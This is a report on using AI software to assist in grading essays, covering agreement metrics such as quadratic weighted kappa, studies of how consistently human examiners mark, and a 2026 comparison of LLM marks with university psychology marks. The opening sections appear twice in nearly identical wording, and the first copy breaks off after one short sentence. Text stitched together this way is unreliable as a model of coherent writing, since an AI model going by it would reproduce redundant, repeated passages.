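# Human Review of AI Grading for Open-Ended Answers: Which Decisions Tutors Should Keep

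## What is assistive grading, and how far do human markers agree with one another?

In assistive grading, software proposes or checks the marks or comments on students' work, and a person decides each student's mark. In this report, "tutor" means the person responsible for the mark, whether a teacher, lecturer, teaching assistant or examiner. A tutor acts as a reviewer when checking a mark proposed by software or another person.

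Subjective responses are answers, such as essays and explanations, for which competent markers can defend different marks. They are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers, which a very simple machine can mark from an answer key. Suppose a course on cities asks, "Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre? Give reasons, in about 200 words." A student can argue either side and earn full marks. The tutor uses a rubric, or mark scheme, which is the written criteria for awarding marks. In this example, the rubric gives 0 for no relevant reason, 1 for a relevant but undeveloped reason, and 2 for a developed reason that the student weighs against an objection.

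In assistive grading, software may read an answer, propose a mark and draft a comment, which the tutor then accepts, changes or discards. Alternatively, the tutor marks first and the software flags the answers on which its own mark differs. Either arrangement can be used in summative assessment, where the mark counts towards the course result, or in formative assessment, where students answer questions to practise and get comments. A wrong mark does much less damage in formative assessment.

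In a human-in-the-loop process, a person must act before a machine's output takes effect. It is less clear how much the person must do, since even clicking "accept" is an act. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, Williamson cites a legal argument that the software is still the decision-maker if the person accepts its output without checking it.

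### Three ways software produces a mark

A fixed rule can mark a question with one right answer, for example by giving the mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" or a misspelling accepted in advance. No such rule can mark the essay on charging drivers. Software for answers like that works in one of three ways, which differ mainly in where they use human judgement.

The oldest is a statistical model of text features. Designers choose features a program can measure, such as an answer's length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and the program turns each answer into a list of numbers. Human markers then mark a batch of answers, and the model finds the weights that best predict their marks from those numbers. To mark a new answer, the program measures its features and applies the weights. With a simple model, an expert can trace exactly how it produced a mark, and the same answer always gets the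 same mark. But length appears nowhere in the rubric above, and longer answers may still tend to score higher. Williamson points out that designers must decide whether to include such irrelevant features, since they can bring the machine's marks closer to human ones.

A neural network trained on human-marked answers does not use the chosen features. Developers give it the text of many answers with their marks, and training adjusts its internal weights until its predictions are close to those marks. They often start from a model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it on the marked answers. Nobody can say in plain terms which properties of an essay produced a mark of 1. The model also learns to reproduce the human markers' habits, good or bad. It works best when trained on marked answers to the question being graded, which is difficult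 for exam boards because they write new questions for each session and rarely try them out first.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can mark an answer when given instructions and a rubric. It needs no marked answers, though a tutor may add a few as examples. Human judgement enters through the wording of the rubric and the prompt, but supplying a rubric does not build it into the model. An LLM may give the same answer different marks on different runs, and the tutor has no control over the data used to train it. LLMs are still attractive because a lecturer working alone, with forty essays to mark in a weekend, can use one system for every question. Some hybrid programs only look for answers that closely resemble one a person has already marked, and copy the mark across.

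In 1966 the American educational psychologist Ellis Page argued that computers could score essays, and in 1968 he published results from a program that did so, Project Essay Grade. Computing was then too expensive for the idea to spread, and Page set it aside for about two decades. The American organisation Educational Testing Service put its own program, e-rater, into commercial use in 1999. Uto's *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) describes how much of the research turned to neural networks in the 2010s, followed by LLMs that mark from a prompt. Uto also reports that, in studies with plenty of marked answers for training, fine-tuned models still tend to match human marks more closely than prompted LLMs do.

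### Measuring agreement between two markers

Suppose ten students answer the question about charging drivers. A tutor and a program each mark all ten answers without seeing the other's marks. This is independent marking, which examiners often call blind marking. The tutor gives three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. The program gives the same marks to eight of the answers, but it gives a 1 to one answer the tutor marked 0 and to one the tutor marked 2.

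| | Program gives 0 | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Tutor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tutor gives 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tutor gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Program's total | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that both markers give the same mark, here 80%. Studies often also report adjacent agreement, the share of answers where the two marks differ by at most one point. Here that is 100%, but this is weak evidence of close agreement because, on a scale from 0 to 2, only marks of 0 and 2 are more than one point apart.

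Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the machine's mark and the human's, ignoring direction. If two of ten answers have a gap of one mark and the rest match, the mean absolute error is 0.2. Signed bias is the average of the machine's mark minus the human's, so if one gap is +1 and the other is −1, they cancel and the bias is 0. A signed bias of zero means the program is neither lenient nor severe on the whole, but it can still make large errors in both directions.

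Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In the example it is 0.82. Correlation ignores whether one marker is consistently harsher than the other. If a program gave every essay exactly ten marks out of 100 fewer than the tutor did, its marks would still correlate perfectly with the tutor's. Correlation also depends on how much the work varies in quality. Meadows and Billington, in a 2005 review of research on marking, cite a demonstration in which two judges agreed 96% of the time but had a correlation of only 0.39.

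Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) tries to fix several of these faults at once, and it is the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brings together. It squares every gap, so that a gap of two marks costs four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the total with what chance would produce if both markers handed out the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s as before, but at random:

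QWK = 1 − (sum of observed squared gaps ÷ sum expected by chance)

The observed sum in the example is 1 + 1 = 2. For the expected sum, *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) gives the rule for each cell of the table: multiply the two markers' totals and divide by the number of answers. The tutor gave three 0s and the program gave six 1s, so chance would put 3 × 6 ÷ 10 = 1.8 answers in that cell, at a cost of 1 each. It would put 3 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.6 answers where the tutor gives 0 and the program 2, at a cost of 4 each, which adds 2.4. The tutor's 0s therefore contribute 4.2. The 2s mirror them and contribute another 4.2, and the 1s contribute 1.6. The expected sum is 10, and QWK is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. (Published formulas, such as the one in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), also divide each squared gap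 by the largest possible one. The division cancels out.)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because QWK corrects for chance, a program that gave every answer a mark of 1 would have a QWK of exactly 0, even though it would match the tutor on 40% of the answers and have a signed bias of zero.

The program's QWK of 0.80 is above 0.70, which Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena report in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* as an acceptance threshold for programs that score alongside people. But its two errors both pull marks towards the middle, a pattern called mark compression. It raised the mark of one of the three weakest answers and lowered the mark of one of the three strongest, so the errors affect only students at the two ends. If the program had instead raised one 0 to a 1 and lowered one 1 to a 0, its marks would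 have had the same spread as the tutor's and QWK would have been 0.83. In this example, QWK differs by only 0.03 between a program that compresses the marks and one that makes scattered errors.

There are other reasons to distrust a lone QWK. Doewes and colleagues get 0.50 for three answers marked 1, 2 and 3 by one person and 2, 1 and 3 by another. If both markers give the last answer a 4 instead of a 3, the value rises to 0.78, even though they agree and disagree exactly as before. On one question in a public collection of school essays, their scoring model reached 0.68 when the target was the higher of two human scores and 0.70 when it was their sum, so it failed the threshold under one convention and passed it under the other. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, varied the sample size, the evenness of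 the marks and the range of the scale, and found QWK unstable or misleading in some conditions. They recommend other statistics, but a simpler remedy for a tutor is to ask for the table.

### How far human markers agree

Much of the evidence on marker agreement in degree work still comes from two British university studies from the 1990s. Laming (1990) analysed an unnamed university examination in which pairs of markers had marked the answers blind. In one year, the correlations between the two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. Meadows and Billington report a less often quoted range of 0.13 to 0.37 for the other year, along with Laming's conclusion that such imprecise marking could not support the degree classes the students received.

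Dracup (1997) reached a more positive conclusion about psychology degrees. First and second markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. Correlations were lower on optional units with few students, and some were not significant. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, the two markers' averages correlated at 0.93, and nearly every student's overall result could be expected to lie within two per cent of its true value.

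I don't think these findings conflict.

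## What is assistive grading, and how far do human markers agree with one another?

In assistive grading, software proposes or checks the marks or comments on students' work, and a person decides each student's mark. "Tutor" here means the person responsible for that mark, whether a teacher, lecturer, teaching assistant or examiner. A tutor who checks a mark proposed by someone or something else is acting as a reviewer.

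A simple machine with an answer key can mark a multiple-choice test. It is harder to mark subjective responses, which are answers, such as essays and explanations, for which competent markers can defend different marks. Suppose a tutor on a course about cities asks, "Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre? Give reasons, in about 200 words." A student can argue either side and earn full marks. The tutor uses a rubric, or mark scheme, which is the written criteria for awarding marks. This one gives 0 for no relevant reason, 1 for a relevant but undeveloped reason, and 2 for a developed reason that the student weighs against an objection.

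In assistive grading, software may read an answer, propose a mark and draft a comment, which the tutor then accepts, changes or discards. Alternatively, the tutor marks first and the software flags the answers on which its own mark differs. Both arrangements can be used for summative assessment, where the mark counts towards the course result, and for formative assessment, where students practise and read comments and a wrong mark does much less damage.

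In a human-in-the-loop process, a person must act before a machine's output takes effect. How much the person must do is less clear, since even clicking "accept" is an act. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, cites a legal argument that the software is still the decision-maker if the person simply approves its output without scrutiny.

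### Three ways software produces a mark

A fixed rule can mark a question with one right answer, for example by giving the mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" or a misspelling agreed in advance, but it can't mark the essay on charging drivers. Software for marking open-ended answers like that essay works in one of three ways, which differ mainly in where humans use their judgement.

The oldest method is a statistical model of chosen text features. Designers choose features a program can measure, such as the length of the answer or the complexity of its vocabulary, and the program turns each answer into a list of numbers. Human markers then mark a batch of answers, and the model finds the weights that best predict their marks from those numbers. To mark a new answer, the program measures its features and applies the weights. With a simple model, an expert can trace exactly how it produced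 a mark, and the same answer always gets the same mark. Length is not in the rubric above, but Williamson points out that designers have to decide whether to include such irrelevant features, because they can bring the machine's marks closer to human ones.

A neural network trained on human-marked answers does not use the chosen features. Developers give it the text of many answers with their marks, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions come close to those marks. Developers often start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it on the marked answers. Nobody can then say in plain terms which properties of an essay produced its mark. The model also learns the human markers' habits, good or bad. It tends to work best when trained on marked answers to the same question it will grade. This is awkward for England's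 exam boards, because they write new questions for each session and almost never try them out first.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can mark an answer when given instructions and a rubric. It needs no marked answers, though a tutor may add a few as examples. Human judgement enters through the wording of the rubric and the prompt, but supplying a rubric does not build it into the model. An LLM may give the same answer different marks on different runs, and the tutor has no control over its training data. Its appeal is that one system can mark every question, and a single lecturer with forty essays to mark in a weekend can use it. There are also hybrid programs, some of which only look for answers that closely resemble one a person has already marked and copy the mark across.

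Automated essay scoring dates from 1966, when the American educational psychologist Ellis Page argued that computers could score essays. In 1968 he published results from a program that did so, Project Essay Grade. Computing then cost too much for the idea to spread, and Page set it aside for about two decades. The American organisation Educational Testing Service put its own program, e-rater, into commercial use in 1999. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), Uto recounts that neural networks took over much of the research in the 2010s, followed by LLMs that mark from a prompt. According to Uto, studies with plenty of marked answers for training have found that fine-tuned models still tend to agree more closely with human marks than prompted LLMs do.

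### Measuring agreement between two markers

Suppose ten students answer the question about charging drivers. A tutor and a program each mark all ten answers without seeing the other's marks. This is independent marking, which examiners often call blind marking. The tutor gives three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. The program gives the same marks except on two answers, one that the tutor marked 0 and one that the tutor marked 2. It gives both a 1.

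| | Program gives 0 | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Tutor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tutor gives 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tutor gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Program's total | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which both markers give the same mark, which is 80% here. Studies often also report adjacent agreement, the share of answers on which the two marks differ by at most one. Here that is 100%, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because on a scale of 0 to 2, marks differ by more than one only when one marker gives 0 and the other gives 2.

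Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the machine's mark and the human's. If the marks differ by one on two answers out of ten and match on the rest, the mean absolute error is 0.2. Signed bias is the average of the machine's mark minus the human's, so if one of those gaps is +1 and the other is −1, they cancel and the bias is 0. A signed bias of zero means that the machine's marks are neither higher nor lower than the human's on average, though individual marks may still be much too high or too low.

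Correlation measures how far two sets of marks rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and in the example it is 0.82. It ignores how high or low the marks are overall, so a program that gave every essay ten marks out of 100 fewer than the tutor did would still correlate perfectly with the tutor. It also depends on how much the work varies in quality. Meadows and Billington, in a 2005 review of research on marking, cite a demonstration that two judges can agree 96% of the time and still have a correlation of only 0.39.

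Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) tries to fix several of these faults at once, and it is the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brings together. It squares every gap, so that a gap of two marks costs four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the total with what chance would produce if both markers handed out the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s as before, but at random:

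QWK = 1 − (sum of observed squared gaps ÷ sum expected by chance)

The observed sum in the example is 1 + 1 = 2. For the expected sum, *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) gives the rule for each cell of the table: multiply the two markers' totals and divide by the number of answers. The tutor gave three 0s and the program gave six 1s, so chance would put 3 × 6 ÷ 10 = 1.8 answers in that cell, at a cost of 1 each. It would put 3 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.6 answers where the tutor gives 0 and the program 2, at a cost of 4 each, which adds 2.4. The tutor's 0s therefore contribute 4.2. The 2s mirror them and contribute another 4.2, and the 1s contribute 1.6. The expected sum is 10, and QWK is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. (Published formulas, such as the one in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), also divide each squared gap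 by the largest possible one. The division cancels out.)

A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance helps expose a program that gives every answer the same mark. If a program gave every answer a mark of 1, it would match the tutor on 40% of them and have a signed bias of zero, but its QWK would be exactly 0.

The QWK of 0.80 is above 0.70, which Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena report in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* as an acceptance threshold for programs that score alongside people. But both of the program's errors pull marks towards the middle, a pattern called mark compression. It raised the mark of one of the three weakest answers and lowered that of one of the three strongest, so the errors affect only students at the two ends. If the program had instead raised one 0 to a 1 and lowered one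 1 to a 0, its marks would have had the same spread as the tutor's and QWK would have been 0.83. QWK therefore differs by only 0.03 between a program that compresses the marks and one that makes scattered errors.

There are other reasons not to rely on QWK alone. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which one person marks three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another marks them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both markers give the last answer 4 instead of 3, QWK rises to 0.78, even though they agree and disagree on the same answers as before. On one question in a public collection of school essays, their scoring model reached 0.68 when the target was the higher of two human scores and 0.70 when it was their sum, so it failed the threshold under one convention and passed under the other. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni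 and Elsayed (2026) varied the sample size, the evenness of the marks and the range of the scale. They found conditions in which QWK was unstable or misleading, and recommend other statistics. A simpler remedy for tutors is to ask for the table.

### How far human markers agree

Much of the evidence on degree work still comes from two British university studies from the 1990s. Laming (1990) analysed two years of an unnamed university examination in which pairs of markers had marked the answers blind. In one year the correlations between the two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. Meadows and Billington give the range for the other year as 0.13 to 0.37, and report Laming's conclusion that marking so imprecise could not support the degree classes the students received.

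Dracup (1997) studied marking in psychology degrees and reached a more optimistic conclusion. First and second markers correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, and less well on optional units with few students, where some sets of marks had no significant correlation. But when Dracup averaged the marks over all units, the two markers' averages correlated at 0.93, which put the overall result of the vast majority of students within about two per cent of its true value.

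The two conclusions can be reconciled. A single mark on one essay is noisy, but a degree result averages many marks, so random errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, and it doesn't help a student who wants to know what a particular essay deserved.

Markers sometimes disagree widely about the same essay. Newstead and Dennis (1994) asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first, and another gave it 50, as Brooks reports in *Double Marking Revisited* (2004). Markers don't reliably agree with themselves either. Readers at California State University scored two essays on a six-point scale. When they scored the essays again a year later, hidden in a large pile, they repeated their first score only 20% of the time.

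How closely markers agree depends heavily on the subject and the type of question. Murphy compared original marks with re-marks for school exams in England in the late 1970s and found correlations of 0.98 or higher on every mathematics paper, but 0.73 on the first paper of an English A level, the exam that pupils take at about 18. The least consistently marked papers tended to be those that relied most on essays.

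Ofqual has the largest body of evidence on marker agreement. Exam boards in England check their examiners by giving them some answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in twenty, without telling them which. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) uses 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017, drawn from these checks and some blind double marking. It estimates how likely a candidate was to get the "definitive" grade, the one that would follow from the senior examiners' marks. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of getting within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95.

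The 0.52 probability depends on how far apart the grade boundaries lie as well as on the marking, so an exam that bunches its candidates together will look worse even if its examiners are just as consistent. Disagreement looks smaller on single questions. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, two markers gave exactly the same mark on six-mark questions between 46% and 75% of the time, and came within one mark between 87% and 98% of the time. English examiners agreed about as often, with no clear change from 2013 to 2017.

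Markers whose scores correlate highly can still disagree on grades. In a 1992 study, moderators re-marked coursework folders for school qualifications. Marks from pairs of moderators correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 in English and 0.91 to 0.97 in mathematics, but about a fifth of the candidates would have received a different grade.

### Why several marks can be legitimate

One reading of the Ofqual figures appears in the title of *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The piece treats the definitive mark as the right one. Rhead and colleagues say that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, that the boards' systems record only one, and that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if the others counted. Both sides accept the data but disagree over the word "wrong". Their disagreement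 hardly matters to a candidate near a grade boundary, because an equally qualified examiner might have given a different grade. Sherwood, a critic of the system who writes for the education magazine SecEd, complains that Ofqual has published these subject figures only once.

Two different marks for the same answer can both be legitimate if the rubric supports each of them. In the essay on charging drivers, a student makes a strong case for the charge, with evidence about traffic, but gives the objection only half a sentence, saying that some people can't afford it but there are buses. One tutor thinks the student has weighed the reason against an objection and gives 2. Another thinks the student only mentions the objection and gives 1. Both tutors can justify their marks from the rubric. A 0 would be an error, because the answer plainly contains a relevant reason.

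The range is wide because this kind of rubric asks the marker to decide which description fits the whole answer best. Williamson calls such schemes levels-based and distinguishes them from schemes in which the marker counts creditworthy points. Real answers are often good in one respect and poor in another, so the marker has to decide which respect matters more, and markers decide this differently. Gibbs, in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2016), describes having several markers mark final-year projects and then rate the same projects on separate criteria. Some markers' marks followed their ratings for subject matter, such as the use of contemporary theory, while others' followed their ratings for writing and referencing. The second group tended to be more generous.

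Markers also disagree because they get tired, misread sentences, or lose their place and skip a paragraph. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish these mistakes from considered differences of opinion.

A tighter rubric would narrow the range, but Meadows and Billington warn that strict mark schemes often damage validity because a good answer that nobody foresaw cannot earn high marks. Gibbs retells the story of a school science question about measuring the height of a tower with a barometer. The scheme allowed only a calculation from air pressure, so markers could agree perfectly while giving zero to pupils who thought of lowering the barometer on a string or timing its fall.

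### What double marking and moderation can do

In double marking, two examiners mark each piece of work independently, and the final mark combines their marks. According to Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), using this method means accepting that examiners can legitimately differ and that a student may have no single true score. English school exams instead use a hierarchy in which the senior examiner's mark counts as the truest.

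Early advocates of combining marks wanted markers to differ. In 1949 Stephen Wiseman had teams of four mark the compositions of eleven-year-olds. He chose markers who were consistent with themselves and welcomed disagreement between them, since each composition was then "illuminated by beams from different angles". Cox objected in 1967 that combining marks produced no greater agreement about an essay's value and was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied two years later that Cox's objection holds only when markers are each very consistent but agree poorly with one another. If they agree reasonably well, the combined mark expresses a consensus, and a larger team makes it more reliable.

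Older experiments found large gains from using more than one marker. When four biology teachers marked the same essay answers, their marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and the averages of pairs correlated at 0.84. Most of the benefit came from the second marker, with the third and fourth adding less. Newer studies found much smaller gains. In a 2005 study, pairing examiners at random brought marks significantly closer to the senior examiner's for at most a quarter of the examiners, and an analysis of 512,224 marks from live exams found only small improvements. Ofqual suggests that changes in the exams may explain the difference. The measure also changed, because the early studies compared markers with one another, whereas the 2005 study compared them with a senior examiner and so assumed that the senior examiner was right.

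Averaging also narrows the spread of marks, so compression occurs in human marking too. Wood and Quinn found in 1976 that double marking still separated candidates better than single marking did. Cost is the main reason double marking has stayed out of English school exams. The boards handled around 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012 and already struggled to find examiners. In 2004 a researcher suggested that software might supply the second mark.

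Moderation is a looser set of checks that bring markers' standards into line through discussion, sampling or adjusting marks afterwards. Meadows, in *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?* (2006), describes a typical university arrangement in which nine lecturers double-marked 45 dissertations over two years, settled their discrepancies at a one-day meeting, and sent a sample to an external examiner. Oddly, the novices' marks changed less in moderation than those of more experienced lecturers, so the size of the change is a poor guide to who marked well.

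Discussion between markers may improve marking more than averaging their marks does. Second markers in a real department usually agree more closely than markers in experiments, which Gibbs attributes to years of informal discussion. Oxford's law faculty had examiners mark in one room so they could compare notes on difficult answers, and ended up double marking only the scripts close to a boundary between degree classes, which took less time than double marking everything. But conferring meant that the marks were no longer independent, and agreement between colleagues who have conferred is weak evidence of what each would have thought alone.

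### Human marks as benchmark and limit

In practice, human marks are the standard for judging software that marks subjective responses. Those marks contain error, so even a perfect program would not match them exactly.

Uto uses classical test theory to calculate how closely a program could agree with averaged human marks. The theory treats every mark as a true score, meaning the average mark a whole population of markers would give, plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores. If reliability is 0.6 for a single marker, two independent markers correlate at about 0.6. Averaging their marks cancels part of the error and raises the reliability to 0.75. A program that predicted every true score exactly would then reach a QWK of about √0.75, or 0.87, against the two markers' average. A program with as much random error as one human marker would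 reach √(0.6 × 0.75), or about 0.67, against the same average.

The two humans agree with each other at only 0.60. A program that scores 0.60 against the average of two markers is noisier than a single marker, who would have scored 0.67 against that average. Its developer can still claim that it agrees with people as well as people agree among themselves. The gap grows as marking gets worse. In a simulation with answers marked from 0 to 10 and a lot of marker error, Uto found a QWK of 0.68 between two simulated markers and 0.89 between their average and a perfect program.

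The calculation assumes that markers' errors are independent and average out to zero. If every tutor in a department marks fluent prose too generously, that bias becomes part of the "true score", and a program that copies it counts as accurate. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues point out in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) that two assessors can reach the same mark from entirely different evidence. A program could give the charging-drivers essay its 2 because the sentences are long. For this reason, Williamson holds that agreement with human marks cannot by itself show that a marking system is valid. Where the aim is to improve on human marking, agreement is the wrong test, since a better marker would sometimes disagree.

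The benchmark also has to consist of marks that people gave independently. A tutor who has already seen the machine's proposed mark may have moved towards it, and any agreement between them would then overstate how well the machine marks. Independent human marks are expensive, and many collections of student work lack them. Corsi and colleagues tested LLMs in 2026 on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, but each assignment had a single moderated mark, so they could not measure how well two humans would have agreed on the same work. They took their human benchmark from published studies, chiefly Dracup's and the better of Laming's two years. To find out whether a program agrees with its tutors as well as they agree with one another, a department will have to double-mark a sample of its own work blind.

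## How closely do machine marks match human marks?

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments that university staff had already marked. These provide one of the most thorough tests of LLM marking on real degree work. Cambridge students contributed 133, all exam essays. Manchester Metropolitan students contributed 456 and Nottingham students 172, a mix of coursework essays, research reports, case studies and other formats.

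In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked all of it. Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's smaller models; usage limits ruled out the larger ones. The models had no marked examples to go by, which is roughly what happens when a tutor pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark.

The researchers wrote 27 versions of the marking prompt by combining three choices. The prompt could include no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries or the university's full rubric. It could also tell the model how marks are usually distributed, with or without a warning that LLMs tend to bunch marks in the middle. Finally, it could ask for a mark outright, have the model consider each criterion first, or have it choose a degree class before a mark. The researchers tried all 27 prompts on a calibration set of 153 assignments, then used the most accurate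 one for each model on the other 608. The figures below come from those 608, which the researchers did not use to choose the prompts.

| University | Best QWK | Best rank correlation, single model | Same degree class as the human mark | Average error, marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 0.67 (GPT) | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 | 0.43 (Claude) | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |
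| Nottingham | 0.420 | 0.46 (Claude) | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |

Averaging the three models' marks gave the highest QWK at each university, but only by a small margin. Rank correlation compares the order in which two markers place the students. Corsi and colleagues take a range of 0.47 to 0.93 from studies of pairs of human markers. The correlation between machine and human marks is within that range at Cambridge and just below it at the other two universities. Of the three models, GPT had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at both other universities.

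An average error of five or six marks out of 100 is larger than it sounds, because British markers use only part of the scale. A program that ignored the essays and gave every Nottingham student the average mark would have a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 7.0, which is the standard deviation of the human marks. Gemini's error on this measure was 6.7, and Claude's and GPT's were both 7.6. The models did rank students better than that program could, and part of their error came from marking about three marks too low overall. At Cambridge, all three had clearly smaller errors than such a program, at 7.3 to 8.2 against 9.0. At Manchester Metropolitan, their errors were only slightly smaller.

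### Compression towards the middle

At all three universities, all three models pulled marks towards about 60, the bottom of the upper-second class. On average, they marked work 11.6 marks higher than humans did when the human mark was below 50, and 11.9 lower when it was a First. When the human mark was between 60 and 64, the models' marks were only 1.7 lower. When humans put two assignments 10 marks apart, a model typically put them 2.5 to 3 marks apart.

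Some of this would happen even with a perfect marker. A human mark of 78 is more likely to be too high than too low, so a more accurate mark would tend to be lower, while the opposite is true of a 42. If human marks had a reliability of 0.6, as in Uto's calculation, an error-free program's marks would rise by 6 for each 10-mark rise in the human marks. For noise in the human marks alone to produce the rise of 2.5 to 3 that Corsi and colleagues found, their reliability would have to be 0.3 or lower. I doubt it was that low, but the study had only one human mark per assignment, so it can't separate this noise from compression by the models.

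Adjusting the marks arithmetically fixes part of the problem. Claude marked too low on the whole, and adding 3.9 to each mark cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Also stretching the adjusted marks to match the spread of the human ones raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6, worse than with no correction. Stretching enlarges mistakes along with real differences. If a model wrongly puts an essay three marks above average, doubling the spread puts it six above.

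### Averaging several models

Averaging works for human markers because their errors are partly independent. Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the three models' marks, including a plain average and one weighted towards models with smaller errors on the calibration set. The weighted average did not significantly outperform the best single model at any university, and the compression remained.

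All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Their marks also agreed most closely with one another at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human marks. A tutor who checks GPT's mark against Claude's therefore gets much weaker confirmation than a second human marker would give.

If a human marker was too harsh on an essay, three accurate models would all appear too generous, so some of the error they seem to share may be in the human mark. That could explain some of the agreement between models, but it wouldn't make averaging any better at removing compression.

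Running the same model again doesn't help much either. The researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, and Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks each time. GPT varied a little more, and 13% of the assignments didn't get the same degree class on all five runs. Averaging a model's runs would reduce that small variation but not the large errors. Averaging marks across models is more useful in practice, because the best model differed between universities and the average came close to the best at each one, so no one had to choose a model.

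### Prompts, universities and writing style

On the calibration set, the typical error differed between the best and worst prompts by 3.3 marks for Gemini, 1.2 for Claude and 0.7 for GPT. Telling the models how marks are usually distributed cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but had no effect for GPT. The warning about compression improved none of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

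I was most surprised that supplying the university's full rubric helped no model on average. It raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks compared with no rubric, and none of the three winning prompts included the full rubric.

Prompts didn't carry over well between universities. The prompt chosen for Gemini ranked first of 27 at Manchester Metropolitan and 18th at Cambridge, where Gemini did best with the full rubric. But the Cambridge ranking is based on only 27 assignments, so some of the change in rankings is probably due to chance.

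The models' average error was larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan had more Firsts and fails, whose marks the models pulled towards the middle, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference. Even for work that humans had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing, the staff's marking habits or noisier human marks could each be responsible, but it isn't possible to tell which from this study. Within each university, the type of assignment made no reliable difference to the size of the errors, although at Manchester Metropolitan the combined mark was 6.0 too low for research reports and 1.4 too low for essays.

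Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary range, sentence length, spelling errors and word count. Five of them correlated reliably with human marks, and 20 with the averaged machine mark. Summary measures of these features, together with the student's university, accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Noise in the human marks explains some of that gap, but correcting for a reliability of 0.6 would raise the 11% only to about 18%. A combined measure of sentence complexity and readability predicted every model's marks but had no detectable link to human marks.

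This means a department can't assume the models give marks for the same things its tutors do, but it doesn't prove the models were marking the style. Good arguments and complex sentences may go together, and at Nottingham the machine marks didn't track the features more strongly overall than the human marks did.

The models' confidence ratings did not help identify marking errors. Claude gave the same rating, 62 out of 100, more than half the time, whatever the essay. GPT's and Gemini's ratings were, if anything, slightly higher when their errors were larger.

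These results cover one discipline in one country, and students volunteered the work, so it may not represent their classes. Marked examples or further training might have improved the models. The prompt that Corsi and colleagues print also has no place for the question the student was answering, so a model would have had the question only if it appeared in the student's submission. A tutor would find it hard to judge an answer's relevance without the question.

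### Studies that found closer agreement

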